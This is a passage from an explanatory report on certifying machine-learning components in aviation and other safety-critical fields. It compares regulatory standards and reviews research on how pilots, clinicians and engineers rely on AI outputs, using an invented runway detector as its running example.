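The FAA objects that ED-324 emphasises how developers build a model over evaluation of the model that will actually fly. It has described six characteristics for which it expects developers to set requirements and provide evidence. The examples for the runway detector are invented:

| Characteristic | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Distance between predicted and labelled corners |
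| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the ODD | Whether the detector draws a box when there is no runway |
| Expected error | Statistical error in prediction | Average corner error on new approaches |
| Level of confidence | How good each calculated output is | Predicted spread of each corner's position |
| Sensitivity | Effect of a change in the input | Movement of the box when the image darkens |
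| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid inputs by the data | Share of position and weather combinations with images |

The objection is reasonable because a careful process can still produce a bad model. Developers may document every image and have independent reviewers check every step, yet deliver a detector that mistakes wet taxiways for runways because nobody considered wet taxiways. Examining the finished detector directly might reveal the mistake.

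SAE International and EUROCAE defended their approach at an FAA meeting in August 2025. They pointed out that a safety assessment of the whole system still comes first and rules out using the standard above level C. System-level requirements govern the model's performance and data as well as the process, so the two organizations call the approach performance-based. They treat the deployed model as ordinary software that either meets its requirements or does not.

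Another reason to examine the process is that the meaning of test results depends on it. Suppose two developers each report ten errors in 10,000 test images, but the first split the images into training and test sets by airport and the second split them at random. The second result gives little evidence of how the component will perform at new airports, and an assessor can only tell the two results apart from the records of how each developer handled the data.

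The two approaches overlap. The FAA's sixth characteristic concerns the development data rather than the deployed model, and the draft standard requires tests of the model both after training and after integration. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each kind of evidence, and the right balance probably depends on the assurance level. For large aircraft, the usual limits are about one failure in 1,000 flight hours for minor failures (level D) and one in 100,000 for major failures (level C). By the rule of three, supporting these figures takes 3,000 and 300,000 failure-free hours, respectively. A test programme could feasibly record the first, and a hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could record the second in a year. For catastrophic failures (level A), the requirement is 3 billion hours. Testing the finished product can therefore provide much of the evidence at the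 levels the draft covers, but not at level A, where the evidence would have to come from the development process, proofs and independent safeguards.

### Pilots' objections to opaque systems

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a more basic objection. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers, and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. It also worries that a system might stop answering at the edge of its operational design domain, or invent an answer without alerting the crew.

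Taken literally, the first demand would exclude the runway detector at every level, because nobody can read a decision from its weights. The second would exclude Level 2, at which the system can act under supervision. EASA's guidance is less strict. It requires technical explanations for engineers and auditors and simpler ones for pilots. Where nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

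Recording data addresses part of the objection. If the aircraft stores each image, box and score, investigators can run the frozen network on the same images after an incident and reproduce its output, apart from small rounding differences. They can then test which changes to the image would have prevented the mistake. They may still not learn why the detector labelled a taxiway as a runway, so they cannot be sure that a correction covers all similar cases.

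The association also insists that calling a system "AI" does not justify controlling or understanding it less than other systems. The authorities largely agree on this, as neither relaxes requirements for a learned component just because it is only one part of a system.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, an earlier standard for cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a learned component can cause an accident without malfunctioning. If an emergency braking system fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume, every part may have worked as designed. ISO 21448 covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

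The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers analyse the known hazardous scenarios and change the design, or restrict its use, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long test drives, and add each one they find to the known group.

The search never shows that nothing is left, but developers can estimate how much they have missed. Suppose they record 10,000 independent trips, and 12 kinds of hazardous scenario occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, uses the number of kinds seen once to predict how often new kinds will appear:

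P(new kind on the next trip) ≈ 12 / 10,000

Roughly one trip in 800 would still involve a kind of hazard that nobody has recorded. This estimate assumes that later trips resemble the test trips, and it does not measure how dangerous the new hazards would be.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for the AI element, the life cycle of its datasets, and the argument that the element is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment. It gives long lists of hazards and pitfalls that developers must address in the safety case or justify leaving out, but it does not prescribe particular tests or a maximum accident rate. The lists help developers avoid forgetting claims, but developers still choose what counts as safe enough.

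These standards also differ in legal status from those in aviation. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a design before sale. In Europe, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle. An American car maker can therefore release a learned component based on its own safety case, which an aircraft maker cannot do.

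### Medical devices and planned changes

Medical regulators face the same problem of retraining as aviation authorities, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles it differently, by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For a model that looks for lung disease in X-rays, for instance, it might specify where new images will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, and which results the new version must achieve.

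If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application. Changes outside the plan, such as use for a different disease, may need one. EASA's approach also allows retraining through controlled changes, but developers assess the effects of each change when it arises. The FDA plan sets the tests and limits in advance, which makes frequent updates practical.

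A poorly written plan can let performance decline in small steps. Suppose the first version finds 95% of diseased lungs, and the plan allows each update to score up to one percentage point lower than the version before it. After five updates, the device may find only 90%, although every update passed. A fixed minimum or a comparison with the original version prevents this. The manufacturer also needs fresh test images from time to time.

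A 2026 international draft on life-cycle management also deals with AI-enabled medical devices, though a draft does not bind any regulator.

### Nuclear safety in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation mostly sets goals and lets operators choose their methods. An operator must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost and effort of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

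The regulator expects the case for a computer-based safety system to have two parts. The first, called production excellence, shows that the developers followed good standards, controlled quality and tested thoroughly. The second, called independent confidence-building measures, has people outside the development team examine the finished system and its tests. If the first part has weaknesses, the operator must compensate for them. The regulator therefore asks for both kinds of evidence that the FAA and the supporters of ED-324 disagree about.

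A neural network would have a weak first leg under the traditional software standards, so an operator would probably claim little reliability for it and rely on something simpler. For example, suppose a function may fail on at most one demand in 100,000. The operator might claim only that a learned early-warning system fails on one demand in 10, and rely on a hard-wired shutdown system that fails on one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together on one demand in 100,000. The learned component then improves safety, but the safety case depends mostly on the shutdown system.

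### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act applies across industries, but not uniformly. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, and cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The high-risk systems listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include safety components of critical infrastructure and of products, for example in robot-assisted surgery.

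A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent body to assess that product. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that realistic failure modes can also make a system high-risk, even when its stated purpose does not. For example, a camera system sold as a convenience that smooths a forklift's steering could qualify if its failure might make the forklift hit someone.

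An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the main dates for high-risk systems. As AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* sets out, obligations for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for products under the laws listed in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. For some of these products, however, the Act works only through other legislation:

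| Product | How the high-risk requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft equipment | Through EU aviation rules | When those rules take effect |
| Cars and trains | Through vehicle and rail legislation | When that legislation includes them |
| Machinery | Through the Machinery Regulation, since the 2026 amendment | The Commission has until August 2028 to add them |
| Medical devices | Directly, if an independent body must assess the device | 2 August 2028 |
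| Safety components of critical infrastructure | Directly | 2 December 2027 |

Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take the high-risk requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards this. A manufacturer of a runway detector would therefore deal with EASA rather than undergo a separate AI assessment. For medical devices, the Act has a provision similar to the American change plans. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as a substantial modification that requires a new assessment.

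The Act does not apply to a learned component at a British nuclear site, because Britain is outside the EU. In an EU power station, a safety component used in supplying electricity could fall under the Act's critical infrastructure category.

Machinery is the most disputed case. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a person. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act's direct requirements would have covered such a brake, but the amendment removed machinery from their scope. The Commission has up to two years to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, and manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections the law does not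 guarantee, and they fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking.

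## Helping people rely on the component only when they should

At EASA's Levels 1 and 2, a pilot can still reject the boxes the runway detector shows. This makes landings safer only if the pilot rejects wrong boxes and follows correct ones. A pilot who follows every box won't catch the detector's errors, and one who ignores them all gets no help from it.

### Measuring reliance

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two failures in how people use automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it would have helped. Lee and See (2004) used the term "appropriate reliance" for the goal of justified trust.

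Trust can also match a system's abilities by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) calls trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, 2020) gives the model's reasoning and its observed behaviour as two possible causes. A pilot who trusts the runway detector because its display looks modern has unwarranted trust, even if the detector is excellent.

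Misuse often takes the form of automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this bias leads people in aviation and monitoring tasks to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag.

Asking people how much they trust a system reveals little about what they will do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an experiment mostly with nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. Two rates describe behaviour directly:

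acceptance of correct advice = correct advice accepted / all correct advice

rejection of wrong advice = wrong advice rejected / all wrong advice

Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector is right on 80 of 100 simulated approaches. Two pilots each say that they trust it "about 80%", and each follows it on 80 approaches:

| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guidance followed | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
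| Wrong guidance rejected | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Guidance followed overall | 80% | 80% |
| Appropriate decisions | 68 | 92 |

Pilot A's average trust looks perfect, but A follows wrong guidance at the same rate as correct guidance. Following every box would have produced 80 appropriate decisions, 12 more than A made. Developers should still report the two rates separately, because A's 16 needless rejections wasted time and fuel, while each of the 16 wrong boxes that A followed could have led to a landing beside the runway.

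These rates can overstate reliance, since a pilot who has already seen the runway may agree with the box without depending on it. Experimenters therefore often ask people for their own answer first, then count how often they switch when the system disagrees. To check whether trust is warranted, experimenters can vary the system's quality and see whether reliance changes too. For the runway detector, pilots could fly the same simulated approaches with a good version and a degraded one.

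### People and models deciding together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. Part of that shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been inflated by chance.

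The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, it fell short of the AI by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows both cases with the same interface and the same AI accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

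Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an experienced pilot would judge this better in clear weather than in haze, where the pilot's own task is harder.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an October 2026 update covering generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (0.53) but not the better of the two alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the same pattern appeared in a nearly separate set of studies, which makes it hard to dismiss.

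Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. A landing aid could work this way, with the pilot confirming that the box is on the right runway and the detector measuring the sideways position. This finding comes from comparing different studies, which does not establish a cause, so developers would have to test the division of work themselves. They should measure the pilot alone, the detector alone and both together, because without all three they cannot tell whether the combination does worse than the better of the two alone.

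### Showing the score

An obvious way to help a pilot decide when to follow the detector is to display a calibrated confidence score. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this with 72 crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Participants predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. After giving their own answer, they could switch to the model's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar cases.

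Without the confidence score, participants switched about equally often whatever the model's confidence. With it, they switched more often when confidence was above 80%, so their trust was better calibrated, but their final accuracy did not improve. The participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. When the score was low, they relied on their own judgement, which was still worse than the model's. Showing a score is therefore most useful if the person has another good source of information, such as a clear view of the runway.

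Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found that calibrating a model's scores was not enough to bring non-experts' decisions into line with its predictions. They then adjusted the scores using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities when making choices. This brought decisions closer to the predictions, but participants' reported trust in the model did not change. Adjusting the scores is a doubtful remedy for a cockpit, because the display would no longer show the best estimate, and pilots who learned what the numbers meant in practice would start correcting for an error that the designers had already corrected.

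It may be better to express the uncertainty in the units the pilot uses to decide. With the earlier interval of ±9 metres at 2 kilometres, the display could show that the aircraft is between 1 and 19 metres left of the centreline. A pilot can compare that range with the 22.5 metres from the centreline to the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway, but has nothing similar to compare with a score of 0.87.

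### Prediction sets on the screen

When someone must choose between labels, the display could show a conformal prediction set. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, judging the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. One group had no help. Another always saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw conformal sets, which were smaller when the model was more certain. The researchers matched how often the two kinds of set contained the right answer.

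People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed sets on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. For online comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed sets. The benefit was largest when the set contained a single label. Conformal sets both signalled uncertainty and contained fewer labels on average, and the experiment cannot separate these two possible causes. The model's top answer alone was right on 67.2% of the comments, and it was more accurate than the assisted people on two of the three tasks.

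*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* points out that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not fully defined. With the earlier threshold of 0.35, the set contains both "runway" and "taxiway" whether their scores are 0.50 and 0.50 or 0.64 and 0.36. A pilot weighing a needless go-around against landing on a taxiway needs to know which scores produced the set.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, avoided this problem by requiring people to choose from the set. In their study, 2,751 lay participants sorted images into 16 categories. Participants working alone were right 76% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Over the whole range of useful settings, participants were more accurate when they had to choose a label from the set than when they could also choose one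 outside it.

The strict version makes an error certain on any image whose set omits the right label. If sets omit it on 5% of images, and people alone would have been right on 60% of those (an invented figure), the system turns a correct answer into a wrong one on 3% of all images. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to limit how often this happens using conformal risk control, with some loss of accuracy. A strict design may suit image sorting, where all errors are about equally serious, but a pilot who can see the runway has to be free to reject every option on the screen.

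### Withholding an output

Designers often assume that when a model abstains, people decide as they would have done without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who treated patients described in written cases. Each patient was short of breath from any combination of three diseases, or from none of them. A model scored each disease separately. For half the clinicians, the system replaced its wrong scores, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model deferred to them. The results for the diseases with these scores were:

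| | Accuracy | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong AI scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a hint that the disease was absent, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such tools, but only 2 points higher among experienced users. However, that comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group included more physicians. The experiment also used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, whereas a real monitor would let some wrong scores through.

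An empty screen in the cockpit could mislead a pilot in the same way. It might mean that the detector sees no runway, that a monitor has rejected the box, or that the aircraft has left the operational design domain (ODD). These call for different responses, so the display should distinguish them.

### Deciding when to alert

Every alert also affects how pilots treat the next one. Suppose we apply the monitor from the earlier invented example to whole approaches. The detector is wrong on 1% of approaches, and the monitor flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the others. A pilot who flies 200 approaches a year then gets about twelve alerts, ten of them false, and may reasonably start to ignore them.

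Suppose the system sounds an alarm only when a second check, such as satellite navigation, also disagrees with the detector. If this check has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first and fails independently, false alarms drop to one every two years, and about three quarters of all alarms are real. The share of errors that trigger an alarm falls from 90% to 81%. A quiet indication on the display could be used when only one check disagrees with the detector. If glare or a fault affects both checks, these figures are too optimistic.

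Acting on an alert should also take little effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra work. For a pilot, continuing to land takes less work than breaking off the landing, so designers should make breaking off as easy as they can, for instance by having the climb-out path ready on the display.

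### Explanations persuade people when the model is wrong

Explanations are supposed to help people spot bad outputs. Zhang and colleagues also showed participants how much each census attribute contributed to a prediction, and found no effect on trust or accuracy. But only nine people took part, so the test could have missed a substantial effect.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports a much larger experiment, with about 100 crowdworkers in each condition. They judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants classified 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, while the AI alone classified 84% correctly. When the display also highlighted the words behind the AI's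 answer, participants classified 88% correctly. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when an expert wrote them.

The averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded people to agree with the AI without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised participants' confidence while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

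This pattern may explain an apparent conflict between the two meta-analyses. The 2024 one found no significant effect of explanations, while in the 2026 one, human-AI combinations with explanations improved more on people alone than those without. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often raises their average accuracy, even an explanation that is just as convincing when the AI is wrong.

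Developers of a safety-critical component need to know how much people's accuracy falls when the component is wrong, because average accuracy can improve despite that fall. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants saw the AI's decision and a heatmap of the image areas behind it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. If the overall effects stayed the same, average accuracy would improve with any AI that was right on more than 26% of images (4.8 / 18.2).

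A cockpit explanation should therefore give the pilot something to check. For example, the message "Box is 150 metres from the position in the airport database" gives the pilot a reason to look again, whereas a heatmap over the taxiway only repeats the detector's mistake in another form.

### From crowdworkers to clinicians and pilots

Most of these experiments used lay people who had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. Studies that found a bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence for it. The survey suggests that crowdworkers have little reason to check advice because they earn more by finishing quickly. The 2026 meta-analysis also found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants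 did.

But even experts can rely on a component when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right on the first ten, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the other 40. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

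Other clinical studies report much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of pathology cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but made the resulting errors worse. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance raised pathologists' accuracy, and they adopted a wrong AI output to the patient's detriment in only 0.2% of observations. That share is of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 4% of observations, for example, the pathologists would have adopted one in twenty of its wrong outputs. Dratsch and colleagues counted only cases with wrong advice, so the two results differ less than they seem to.

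There is far less evidence from pilots. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), two test pilots and three engineers watched recordings of flights they had tested and rated their trust in the automation from moment to moment. Such ratings can show which events raise or lower trust, but not whether an airline pilot would reject an incorrect runway location in time. The raters also already knew how each flight had ended.

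Experiments with lay people are thus a reasonable guide to which mechanisms to look for, such as explanations that make people trust the component too much, but the sizes of the effects do not transfer to pilots. Developers of a landing aid need to test it with line pilots in a simulator and include wrong guidance in the conditions where the detector actually fails.

### Training users and handing over control

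If the detector rarely makes errors, pilots cannot learn its weaknesses from normal flying. With one error in 1,000 approaches, a pilot who flies 200 approaches a year will see one in about five years. Until then, the pilot sees only correct outputs, as with the ten correct mammograms. Training therefore has to include errors far more often than normal flying does, for example in ten of 50 simulated approaches, with immediate feedback. Instructors must also state the true error rate, or pilots may expect the detector to fail on one landing in five and stop using it.

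Knowing when the detector fails is more useful to a pilot than knowing how often it fails. A pilot who has seen it confuse wet taxiways with runways at dusk can watch for those conditions. This knowledge becomes outdated when the detector is retrained. Zhang and colleagues note that frequent updates can lead people to accept or reject advice at the wrong times, even if the model improves overall, so a new version may require new pilot training as well as new tests.

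After some failures, the pilot has to take over. EASA told civil aviation directors in 2026 that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that the role needs training, alerts, a way to override the system and a way to recover. In the earlier example, an automatic fallback needed about 29 metres of height to handle a new fault. The aircraft sinks 3.7 metres each second, so if a pilot needs another 5 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and act, the minimum height rises to about 48 metres. If one pilot in twenty needs 12 seconds, the minimum must be more than 70 metres to protect that pilot too. Designers should base the limit on the slow responses, because a limit based on the average would leave slower pilots too little height to recover.

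They can also make handover routine. If the system returns control at 100 metres on every approach, pilots expect the handover and practise it daily. An unexpected handover should tell the pilot what has failed and which instruments still work, while the autopilot holds a steady path for as long as that is safe. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, covers these needs in cockpits and control centres. For controllers, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) combines a regulated assessment framework with trials involving people.

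### Can human oversight count as a safeguard?

The best argument for human oversight is that a person has different information from the component. A pilot sees the whole scene, hears the radio and knows which runway the controller assigned. The combined score of 90% on bird photographs shows that people and a model can correct each other's mistakes. People can also respond to situations outside the ODD, such as a vehicle parked across the runway.

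The main argument against oversight is that people are poor at watching for rare failures and tend to miss errors the system does not flag. Their errors also coincide with the model's. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people also had more difficulty with the cases on which the model was unsure. For the runway detector, suppose a pilot notices 95% of misplaced boxes in clear air but only 40% in glare, and glare causes 80% of them. The pilot then catches 51% of the errors (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40%). A test in clear air alone would suggest that oversight cuts undetected errors by a factor of twenty, but the actual factor is about two.

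Oversight may also weaken if people who use the component lose the skills they need to take over. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After the doctors began using AI, their detection rate in colonoscopies without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the same effect in a planned trial. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The share in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was:

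| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly from before to after, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. But for experienced doctors, the 95% range includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial weakens the case for rapid loss of skill but doesn't rule it out, and it provides little evidence about pilots who use an aid for years. Airlines can guard against the risk by scheduling landings without the detector and tracking how well pilots fly them.

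On balance, a safety case can count the pilot as a safeguard, but only at the rate at which pilots in trials caught the detector's errors, in the conditions where it fails and within the time available. A pilot who catches half or even nine tenths of the errors is valuable when the detector is an aid in daylight, but where a failure would be catastrophic, the remaining safeguards could be required to miss no more than one error in a million.

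### Engineers and certifiers as users

People also rely on learned components before the first flight, when engineers decide that a model is ready and certifiers accept the evidence. EASA covers explanations for development and later investigations under AI assurance, and explanations for the crew under human factors. A pilot has seconds and needs to know only whether to follow the detector's box, whereas an engineer can spend a week finding out why it selected a taxiway.

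Engineers can be misled even when they have more time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* cites research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much before deployment. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a related result with clinicians, in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased AI advice.

Some explanation methods barely depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced similar heatmaps. Such a heatmap can outline the runway because the runway has sharp edges, whether or not the detector uses them. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and others trained models to depend on misleading signals in the images. The explanations they tested were ineffective at revealing a signal the user did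 not already suspect, and sometimes indicated a signal the model did not depend on.

Heatmaps can still suggest what to test. If one highlights the grass beside the runway, engineers can change the colour of the grass and see whether the detector's box moves. The evidence about the detector comes from that experiment, not from the heatmap. A certifier who receives convincing heatmaps should ask whether a faulty detector would have produced different ones.

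Developers can test whether an explanation tool helps engineers find faults by planting one. They might train one detector on images in which every runway has a small mark in the corner, and another on clean images. Engineers who don't know which is which then examine both, some with the tool and some without. The tool is useful if it helps them find the planted fault without often leading them to suspect the clean model. This test measures the same two rates for the people who approve the component as for pilots.

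The same approach can estimate how many errors a review of the assurance evidence misses. Suppose someone plants ten errors in a copy of the test records, such as shifted labels or duplicated airports, and the reviewers find eight of them along with 12 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 15 genuine errors in total (12 / 0.8), and about three remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because planted errors are limited to those someone thought of, and genuine errors are therefore probably harder to find.
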